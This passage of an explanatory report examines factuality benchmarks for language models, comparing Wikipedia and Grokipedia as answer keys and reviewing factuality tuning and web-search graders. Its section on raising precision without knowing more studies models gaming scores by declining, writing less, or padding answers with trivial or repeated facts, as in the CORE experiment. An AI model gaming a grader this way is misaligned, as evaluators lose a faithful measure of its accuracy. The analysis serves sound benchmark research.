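Who edits an article also depends on its subject. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* found, across several language editions, that the more closely a topic belongs to one country, the larger the share of its editors who come from there. Austrians, for example, disproportionately edit the article on Vienna. This probably improves articles on tram routes and local politics, because residents know the sources. But when two countries remember a war differently, editors from one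 of them may write most of the text that a benchmark treats as correct.

### What if Grokipedia were the key?

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased to the left. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes but cannot edit the text. Grokipedia started with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as the English Wikipedia, and by August 2026 xAI claimed more than six million on the site's homepage.

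These studies compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia. They don't grade language models against Grokipedia, but they give some idea of which grades would change if it replaced Wikipedia as the reference.

Checking claims against Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia would leave many results the same, because Grok copied much of Grokipedia's text from Wikipedia. At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice saying so. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that these articles averaged 0.90 on a measure of similarity to Wikipedia, where 1 means practically identical, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies. For example, both encyclopedias introduced an Indian power station with the same error, "Commissioned on 1996". A claim that appears in both therefore often has only one independent source.

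Articles on prominent and disputed subjects differ more. Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from Wikipedia's most-edited pages and their Grokipedia counterparts, and found two distinct groups, with 34% of the pairs very similar and 66% more divergent. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compares articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Who did what to whom is largely the same in both encyclopedias, but Grokipedia's evaluative language is more moralised and emphasises conflict more. This suggests that replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia as the answer key would affect a test of names and events less than a test of descriptions.

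In an example from *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion law in April 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". If used as ground truth, either sentence would support the date, but only Grokipedia's would support the description. That description is probably accurate, though Wikipedia's editors chose not to include it in their sentence.

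They tested whether this was typical by running a program over the biographies of 1,614 US politicians. For each sentence, the program estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the second. In February 2026, Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia by 0.126 on average, and Democratic ones by only 0.001. The difference also depended on how conservative the politician was. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, lean rose by 0.437 per unit of the politician's conservatism on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles therefore leaned further left than Wikipedia's for very liberal politicians and further right for conservatives.

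The program cannot distinguish an article that takes a conservative's side from one that describes conservative positions at length, and Grokipedia's articles are long. Wikipedia's own slope shows that descriptions alone can raise the measure. Koch and Posztos also found that, across 98,013 biographies of all kinds, lean differed by only 0.002 on average between the two encyclopedias. This difference would probably have little effect on a benchmark about footballers and chemists.

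The choice of sources differs more generally. Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted each encyclopedia's citations using the list that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

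On its own, this comparison is circular, because it measures how far Grokipedia agrees with Wikipedia's editors about sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated it with ratings from outside Wikipedia. (Triedman also does contract work for a Wikimedia company.) Sources rated 0.6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The gap is smaller than on the editors' list, but in the same direction. Grokipedia also cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

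Bad sources can put false claims into the answer key. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta describes finding a claim in her own Grokipedia entry that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says the claim is fabricated and that the entry's source was a commentator she considers a crank. A model scored against that version of the entry would gain a point for repeating the claim. She also objects that Grokipedia leaves it unclear whether vaccines cause autism, which they do not.

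The most thorough check of a single biography comes from its subject. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article about him and none in the 700-word Wikipedia article. If the Grokipedia article has about as many facts per word as the ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study, it contains some 1,250 atomic facts, many of them repeated, and about 2.5% are wrong, a lower rate than the headline suggests. Adair also thinks the Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism of his work, so it would not support some true claims about him.

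A longer and less careful key supports a larger share of both true and false claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short key supports 80% of a model's true claims and 2% of its false ones, while a long key supports 92% and 15%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 72% with the short key and 84% with the long one, which is closer to its real accuracy. A model that is right half the time would score 41% and 54%, so the long key would overstate its accuracy. Researchers therefore could not use a higher score against Grokipedia to determine which key was better.

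A second Grokipedia article, titled "Bill Adair", is worse because it merges the journalist with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. It describes one man who managed the Chicago White Sox and later won a Pulitzer Prize. Chiang and Lee designed their metric to catch such mixtures in biographies that models write, but it works only if the reference article is about one person.

Grok would also have an unfair advantage. If something in its training data led it to write a falsehood into an article, it could well repeat the falsehood in a test, where it would match the answer key. Models can learn mistakes made by Wikipedia's editors, but no developer's model writes most of Wikipedia.

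Keeping a stable copy would be difficult too. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no changes to articles after 24 April. SpaceX began selling shares to the public on 12 June, but Grokipedia's article on the company still did not mention this at the beginning of August. The public log had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted were listed as rejected, although the changes were sometimes still in the text. Koch and Posztos, citing this report, write in November that Grokipedia still does not review users' edits. Adair and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) both report that updates had resumed by the end of September.

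### How many test items depend on these choices?

Most facts in most tests are undisputed, and many benchmark builders try to avoid disputed ones. SimpleQA's questions must have a single answer, FACTS Parametric excludes disputed topics, and FActScore's annotators agreed on 91% of labels overall. A model that agrees with Wikipedia's editors about a birthplace or the year of an election is usually right.

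Agreement with Wikipedia can also be evidence of accuracy on topics people dispute. On vaccines and autism, Wikipedia's rules about sources and how much weight to give each view lead editors to follow medical research, so a model that contradicts the editors is almost certainly wrong. The rules help much less with Pratt's ranking or Fischer's occupation, because neither question has a body of experts to follow.

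None of the benchmarks discussed so far reports how many of its items depend on an editorial judgment. The closest figure comes from FActScore, whose annotators disagreed on about 9% of facts. About 70% of those disagreements, or roughly 6% of all facts, involved debatable support. But this estimate includes cases unrelated to editors, such as exactly when a cricketer joined the England team. It also misses every case in which the editors' choice was so clear that both annotators followed it, as they might well have done with Oboh's nationality.

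If about 6% of the facts are debatable, agreement with the editors on them has a limited effect on comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally accurate on everything else, but one matches the editors on 80% of the debatable facts and the other on 50%. The first would lead by 1.8 points. That would not explain a ten-point gap, but it could easily determine which of two leading models ranks first.

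Researchers could get a better estimate of how often a score rewards agreement with Wikipedia's editors without much difficulty. *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia* used the complete revision histories of seven science articles, some on politically controversial topics, to count how often people edited them and how many words they changed. Researchers could do the same for the sentences behind a benchmark's gold answers and flag those that editors had repeatedly rewritten. They could also grade one set of model outputs against two encyclopedias and count the labels that changed. They would then have to read the changed labels one by one, because the count would not distinguish a difference of opinion about the word "inventor" from a biography that merged two people named Bill Adair.

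## What do models learn when Wikipedia support is the training reward?

Developers can use a factuality metric to train a model as well as to test it. In factuality tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and developers score each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. They then train the model to write answers more like the high-scoring ones. This is much cheaper than paying people to check every answer, but the metric's mistakes also affect what the model learns. If Wikipedia omits a fact, training can discourage the model from stating it.

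### Turning scores into preferences

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore in this way. They chose 355 well-known people with Wikipedia pages, 296 for training and 59 for testing, and had Llama-1 7B, a small open model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each. The paper illustrates the scoring with a biography that says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and is a renowned flutist. Only Paris is right, so a correct article would support one of the three claims.

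Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. In each pair, the biography with the larger share of supported claims wins, and ties drop out, which leaves at most 13,320 pairs for the 296 people. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on the pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

Here *w* is the winning answer and *l* the losing one. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the winning answer becomes more likely relative to the losing one.

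The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on the test biographies. "Correct" means that FActScore found support in Wikipedia.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Tuned on Wikipedia support | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Tuned on model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

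Tuning on Wikipedia support removed more than half of the errors and added correct facts, so the model did not improve its score merely by writing less. The same method raised the share of correct facts in answers to medical questions from 63.5% to 78.3%.

The reward in the last row did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This reward produced about three-quarters of the gain in precision, although the biographies contained fewer correct facts. Much of the benefit of factuality tuning may therefore come from training a model to state facts it can already recall reliably.

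Tian and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model had only learned to exploit the automatic grader. People rated the Llama-1 biographies 58.2% accurate before tuning and 84.6% after, a gain about as large as FActScore's. On the medical answers, human ratings rose by 17.6 points and FActScore by 27.2, so part of that improvement may exist only in the automatic score. Because the raters worked from a named Wikipedia article, their ratings are good evidence that Wikipedia supported more of the text, but they don't show how tuning affected true claims that Wikipedia omits.

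Tuning also changed the models' style, which the reward did not measure. GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama-1 less conversational than the untuned version on 31 of 40 questions. One example biography listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

DPO's loss uses only which answer won, so training makes the false sentences in a winning answer more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by learning only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect sentences in rejected ones. This is an improvement when the labels are right, but if a true sentence in a rejected answer is labeled incorrect because the reference omits the fact, the method trains the model directly against that sentence.

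### More accurate training text can make a model less accurate

Training a model on more accurate text can lower its factuality score, as Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in a pilot study for *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies and scored them with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The model scored 39.1% from memory and 55.4% when given retrieved passages. Training it to imitate the retrieval-based biographies lowered its score from memory to 35.7%. When they used DPO with the retrieval-based biographies as winners and the model's own as losers, the score fell to 23.5%, and the average number of errors rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When they used FActScore to choose both winners and losers from the model's own biographies, the score rose to 41.6%.

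Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text contained facts the model had not already learned. By imitating that text, the model learned to make detailed statements whether or not it had the information to get them right.

Their main experiment used the larger Llama-2 70B and a reward that checked claims against retrieved passages. Compared with ordinary instruction-following training, training for factuality alone cut the average number of errors per biography from 35.0 to 23.9, but also cut supported facts from 24.6 to 19.8. On general requests, a GPT-4 judge preferred the factuality-only model's answers just 40.8% of the time. Their full method, which trains for both goals, produced 25.9 supported facts and 28.5 errors, and the judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained only to follow instructions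 wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the model trained for both goals wrote a fairly short one, which is sensible when a model has little information about its subject.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends the comparison to three models and covers film and book plots and medical terms as well as biographies. The researchers filtered the claims in a text, merged the remaining ones into a new text and trained the model to imitate it, without using a reward. One filter kept the claims that the subject's Wikipedia page supports. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. All the versions below kept equal numbers of claims, so that differences in length would not affect the results.

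| Text used to train on biographies | Mistral 7B: supported | Mistral 7B: facts per answer | Mistral 7B: declined | Llama-2 7B: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| Own text, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 60.5% |
| Own text, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 65.9% |

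As the row for random claims shows, keeping claims without regard to accuracy produced about half of Mistral's total gain and almost a third of Llama-2's, presumably because the models learned to write less and decline more often. The rest of the gain came from choosing better claims. Even with the best method, the number of supported facts in each of Mistral's answers fell from about 19 before training to about eight.

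The probe did better than the Wikipedia filter, but it still depended on Wikipedia because the researchers used Wikipedia pages to label its training claims, which were about other people. They also graded the final models against Wikipedia.

According to the paper, a Wikipedia page may lack true information that the model learned elsewhere. The Wikipedia filter deletes such claims from the training text. If no claims remain, the program substitutes a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person. A model that has learned several true facts about someone with a very short article could therefore learn to give this refusal instead of stating them. The study does not measure how often this happens, but it does show that refusals can spread to other subjects. After probe-filtered training on plots, Mistral declined 44.5% of requests for biographies. Training on medical terms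 had almost no such effect.

### How to raise precision without knowing more

A model can raise its precision without learning any new facts. Suppose a model writes biographies of a famous person and an obscure one, with 20 facts in each. Wikipedia supports 16 facts about the famous person and eight about the obscure one, so the model's average precision is 60%. The table shows four ways to improve that score, assuming the model can tell which of its facts are most likely to be supported.

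| What the model does | Famous person | Obscure person | Score | Different supported facts, without trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes both biographies as before | 16/20 | 8/20 | 60% | 24 |
| Declines the obscure person | 16/20 | None | 80% | 16 |
| Writes only its ten safest facts | 10/10 | 8/10 | 90% | 18 |
| Restates one supported fact 20 times | 36/40 | 28/40 | 80% | 24 |
| Adds 20 trivial facts, such as "she was a person" | 36/40 | 28/40 | 80% | 24 |

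FActScore leaves declined prompts out of its average, and its software applies a length penalty only to responses with fewer than ten facts. Declining and writing less both remove some false claims, so users may well prefer the results. Repeating facts or adding trivia can raise the score without removing any errors.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to write either trivial or repetitive biographies to test how far padding could raise a score. Its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0% with trivial facts and to 78.0% with repetition. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training to write trivial biographies. The trivial biographies also raised Mistral's score from 61.7% to 84.8% on SAFE, which checks claims through web searches instead of Wikipedia.

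In another test, a program falsified roughly half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Core, their remedy, filters the claims before the grader checks them. A language model trained to recognise implication compares the claims, and Core never keeps two if one implies the other. If a text states both that Michael Collins was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, only one claim can count. To choose between them, Core gives each claim *c* a weight for how informative it is:

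weight(*c*) = −log P(*c* given obvious background facts)

For biographies, the background facts include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A claim that is 90% likely given these facts has a weight of about 0.1, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. Core selects the compatible claims with the largest total weight and excludes those that the background facts already imply. The score is the share of the remaining claims that are supported.

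| Mistral 7B biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

In the invented example above, Core would return the padded biographies' score to 60% if it kept all the original facts. It would not change the scores of 80% for declining or 90% for writing less, because it filters the claims a model makes and does not look for missing ones. Its results also depend on how accurate the implication model is, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every way of inflating a score.

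Repetition seems to have little effect on FActScore in ordinary texts. *DnDScore* (2024) used Core to remove duplicate claims from the output of several splitting methods, and FActScore changed by less than two points for all but one method, for which it fell by almost four. Core is therefore most useful when a model has been trained to raise its FActScore.

### What happens when the reward searches the web?

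DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and the program scores them, so the model has more chances to find weaknesses in the reward. Search-R1 trained its search agents with online reinforcement learning, but it rewarded short answers that matched a gold answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied online reinforcement learning to long answers from Llama-3.1 8B. They replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, using a faster version of a checker called VeriScore. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was

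*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ·log(1 + *F*) + μ·*b*

*T* is the number of claims, and *F* is the number that the search results support. The first term measures precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, with *b* equal to 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms.

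When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article, which would score very well on precision and detail but be useless.

They then trained separate models with different parts of the reward and tested them on six sets of prompts.

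| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

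Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the answers the judge rated worst. The model had added correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two points, and the judge then preferred the model's answers more than 50% of the time.

The precision reward did not make answers less detailed in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues warn that optimising for precision can do so. One possible reason is the extra 1 in the denominator. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.50 for precision, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, scores 0.98. A refusal with no claims scores 0, so declining to answer, which helps under FActScore, does not help here.

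The study used no human raters. A standard version of VeriScore and a stronger judge graded the final models, so the gains are less likely to depend on one program's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore rely on Google Search, so a model that repeats a web page's mistake could get credit for it in both training and testing.

Other papers add different safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a list of facts prepared before training. It also rewards quality and correct format, and penalizes length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a reward for the right final answer with the average factuality of the reasoning steps, so a model that reaches the right answer through false statements doesn't get the full reward.

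### Measuring what an answer leaves out

To detect omissions, a metric needs a list of the facts an answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) therefore used Formula 1 races instead of Wikipedia. Timing data give the laps on which a driver stopped, the tyres used and the finishing position, so a program can list every fact an explanation of a team's strategy should include. The program can then measure recall, the share of those facts that a model states correctly, and combine it with precision in an F1 score.

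In the study's Portuguese results, xAI's grok-4.3 was the most precise of six models, with four of the others within 0.04 of it, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last on F1. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most precise, at 89.7% compared with Grok's 87.8%, but Grok stated more of the relevant facts, 83.8% compared with 73.0%, and ranked first on F1. The models' order on F1 differed from their order on precision in both languages, though much less in English.

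Telling models to include every fact they could support did not help. Average recall across five models fell from 60% to 47%. No human raters checked these scores. The study also did not train the large models on precision, so it shows what a precision score can miss but does not show what models learn when precision is the reward.

Adding recall to a test based on Wikipedia would be harder. A program could count how many of an article's facts a biography repeats, but the article is not a complete list of true or important facts. The score would therefore reward a model for including what the article's editors chose to include.

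### Do models learn to defer to Wikipedia?

Prompting alone can move a model's answers closer to Wikipedia's wording. In *According to* (2023), Weller and colleagues tested instructions such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". They measured the answers with QUIP-Score, the share of short character sequences in an answer that also appear in a chosen body of text. On ChatGPT, every such prompt matched or raised the score the model got without an added instruction. Prompts that discouraged the model from relying on such text left the score unchanged or lowered it.

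The best prompts also improved results by up to 6% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on HotpotQA. Both datasets take their answers from Wikipedia, so the model may have become more accurate or may only have agreed with Wikipedia more often. QUIP-Score has a similar limit because it counts an error copied word for word as a match. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) goes beyond prompting and trains models to quote their training data. Quotations make an answer easier to trace, but the source can still be wrong.

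A reward based on Wikipedia could in principle teach a model to repeat Wikipedia's errors. Suppose a model gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 34 in half of its answers and as 29 in the rest. If the checker uses the article that wrongly gave his age as 29, training will favour the false answer. This can happen only if the model already gives the wrong age sometimes, which is plausible when its training data includes the same article. None of the training studies described here tests for this. Researchers could test for it directly using the errors that Bayer confirmed in featured articles. They would train a model with its answers checked against a snapshot from before the corrections, and count how often those answers changed from the truth to the old error.

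Training a model to leave out true facts is probably a more common problem, because omissions in Wikipedia seem to cause more false penalties than errors do. Suppose one biography of Hibo Wardere has ten true facts, including the memoir that Wikipedia omits, and another has only the nine that Wikipedia supports. The first scores 90% and the second 100%, so DPO would train the model towards the shorter one. Over many such pairs, a model might learn to avoid the kinds of facts that articles tend to omit, even when it knows them.

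The closest evidence comes from FactGRPO, the tuned model that did better than its base model when scored against Wikipedia but worse when scored against the web. This suggests that a model can learn to agree more with Wikipedia without becoming more accurate by a broader standard. The results do not show whether FactGRPO started repeating Wikipedia's errors, stopped mentioning facts that Wikipedia omits, or changed in some other way.

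## Do web searches, experts or dated sources make better answer keys?

A checker that searches the web can confirm that Hibo Wardere wrote a memoir, even though Wikipedia omits it. Specialists can judge claims that no encyclopedia covers, and an answer key that records dates can help graders distinguish an outdated answer from an invented one. All three alternatives cost more than a free copy of Wikipedia and introduce errors of their own.

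### What a web search adds

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Some prompts ask about a particular person or place, and others about a broad concept.

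*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE works. A language model first splits an answer into claims, using FActScore's prompt plus a short description of the task. It then rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and drops claims that it classifies as irrelevant to the question. The program searches Google for each remaining claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it.

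SAFE's relevance step makes many mistakes. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of a Sicilian castle that the answer had called particularly beautiful, though a stricter reader might agree with removing it because the question was mainly about how castles looked inside. SAFE also has FActScore's problem with overlapping facts. It split a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

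According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's developers tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies. The human labels record what Wikipedia supports. If SAFE finds Wardere's memoir on the web and accepts the claim, it is right but disagrees with the human label. Comparison with these labels therefore cannot measure a web checker's accuracy until someone determines which side was right in each disagreement.

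Searching the web also doesn't remove Wikipedia from the test. Nearly half of the names in *WildHallucinations* had a Wikipedia article among their web pages, and SimpleQA's annotators, who could cite any site, mostly chose Wikipedia. When a person has an article, a web checker will often retrieve it, along with other pages that may have copied from it. Web search mainly helps by covering facts that Wikipedia omits. The checker can still accept errors from Wikipedia or from other sites, such as HuffPost's claim about Chris Pratt's ranking.

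Search results now include Grokipedia too. In January 2026, The Indian Express's *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reported a test by *The Guardian* in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, cited Grokipedia nine times across its answers to more than a dozen questions. In one answer it repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. The test did not cover grading, but a grader with the same search tool could read the same page and accept the claim. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, where Wikipedia has the largest gaps and a web search should help most, but not when prompted to repeat misinformation about well-known subjects such as the attack on the US Capitol.

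### Claims that the web cannot settle

Song and colleagues built VeriScore to avoid checking unverifiable statements, such as advice, opinions and the comparison of a plant pigment to "a superhero cape". It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify that event or state. It then uses each claim as a Google query and gives a language model up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short excerpt.

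Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. They were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance step, which would have removed some of the useless claims. That step removes only about a tenth of all claims, so including it would probably not have reversed such a large preference.

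VeriScore prompts a model to extract facts that can be verified against reliable sources, "e.g., via Wikipedia". *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, uses the same example to define a verifiable claim. Wikipedia can therefore influence which claims count as checkable even when Google supplies the evidence.

People in the study read the search results for 320 claims and found that the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42.2%. In nearly all the inconclusive cases, the results did not mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. For example, one claim in a separate analysis was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but the results did not mention the period and the stuffed tigers together.

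Song and colleagues then examined 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely. Two were too vague to check, and opening the full web pages confirmed one. Further searching found weak evidence against one of the other 12 and settled none of the rest. Web searches therefore leave gaps in the evidence, as Wikipedia does. VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported", because so few claims were contradicted. In this sample, only nine of the 144 unsupported claims were contradicted.

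VeriScore does improve on FActScore by penalising answers that say too little. Let *P* be the share of an answer's claims that the search results support, *S* the number they support, and *K* a target for the number of supported claims. The score, which SAFE's developers devised, is

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

For biographies, *K* was 26. A biography with 13 claims, all supported, has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. One with 40 claims, of which 26 are supported, has *P* = 0.65 and *R* = 1, so it scores 0.79 despite 14 unsupported claims. A reader who cares most about avoiding errors would prefer the first. *K* depends on the other models in the test. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims.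 If the medians were 26 and 18, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.78 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second.

Cost is another drawback. Song and colleagues paid $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, to evaluate 400 of GPT-4o's answers by prompting commercial models. They then trained smaller open models to do the same work without those fees.

### Does a third label help?

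Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep undecided cases separate. Their checker, VERIFY, splits an answer into units and labels each by type to skip questions and disclaimers. It rewrites the factual units so that each makes sense on its own, then searches Google in five rounds, improving the query each time. Llama 3 70B then labels each unit supported, unsupported or undecidable. An example of an undecidable unit is the statement that two graphics cards differ "relatively little" in memory bandwidth, which depends on what counts as little.

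FactBench itself is a set of 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, taken from a million real conversations with chatbots. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used VERIFY to find the prompts that most often led models into trouble. For an answer with *V* verifiable units, of which *U* are unsupported and *D* undecidable, the score is

*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*

An undecidable unit therefore counts as half an error. The square root limits how much the correct statements in a long answer lower its *H*. An answer with two unsupported units out of four and one with eight out of 64 both have *H* = 1, although the second answer's error rate is only a quarter of the first's.

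The table shows the share of units that four methods accepted on the hardest prompts. Factcheck-GPT, another checker, relies on a language model's memory when it finds no evidence.

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5% | 64.7% | 84.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3% | 65.8% | 82.8% | 70.1% |
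| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 64.8% | 83.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points depending on the method. The methods differ in both how they split text and what evidence they use, so the table does not isolate the effect of replacing Wikipedia. The four models' scores are within two points of one another under FActScore and span seven points under VERIFY.

The third label, "undecidable", explains why the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one under VERIFY. The larger model had a lower share of unsupported units but the highest share of undecidable units of any model, mainly because it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known". With only two labels, this would look like a loss of accuracy.

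Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also had people label 4,467 units from 160 answers, and VERIFY's results correlated better with the human labels than the other methods' did. However, the annotators had only two labels, "Factual" and "Other", and "Other" covered both refuted and undetermined claims. The study therefore supports VERIFY's decisions about what is factual, but doesn't show that it correctly separates refuted claims from undetermined ones. The annotators agreed on 85.9% of the labels, compared with 91% in the FActScore study. The prompts were harder and more varied, so the lower agreement doesn't show that the web is a worse source than Wikipedia, but it does show that people with access to the whole web still disagree about many claims.

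### FActScore's prompts without FActScore's key

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, takes prompts from FActScore and LongFact but grades the answers using web searches rather than Wikipedia. OpenAI's o3 model lists the relevant claims in each answer without repetition. Another copy of o3 then checks the claims in batches of ten, using a browsing tool for up to three searches per claim, and marks each one true, false or unsure.

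On FActScore's prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports error rates with browsing of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and 5.7% for o3 (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Without browsing, the rates are 3.7% and 24.2% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). Subtracting these rates from 100% does not give FActScores, because FActScore counts every unsupported claim against the model, whereas the card describes its rates as errors and does not explain how "unsure" claims affect them.

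Another problem with the rates with browsing is that the model and the grader both search the web, so they can copy the same mistake from the same page. The rates without browsing are better evidence of what the model knows. GPT-5's lead probably isn't explained by o3 grading its own answers, since any bias in favour of its own work should have helped o3.

OpenAI compared a similar grader, which it uses on real ChatGPT conversations, with human judgments, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. That is plausible, since a model can search quickly and at length, but the card gives no figures for the inspection and does not identify who carried it out. The 75% figure also cannot be applied to the results on FActScore's prompts, because those used a different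 grader.

OpenAI continued to use tests with fixed answers. The same card reports SimpleQA results, and OpenAI's later addendum on sensitive conversations uses SimpleQA to measure hallucination. A reader comparing results across these documents will therefore find scores based on two kinds of answer key.

### Experts make mistakes too

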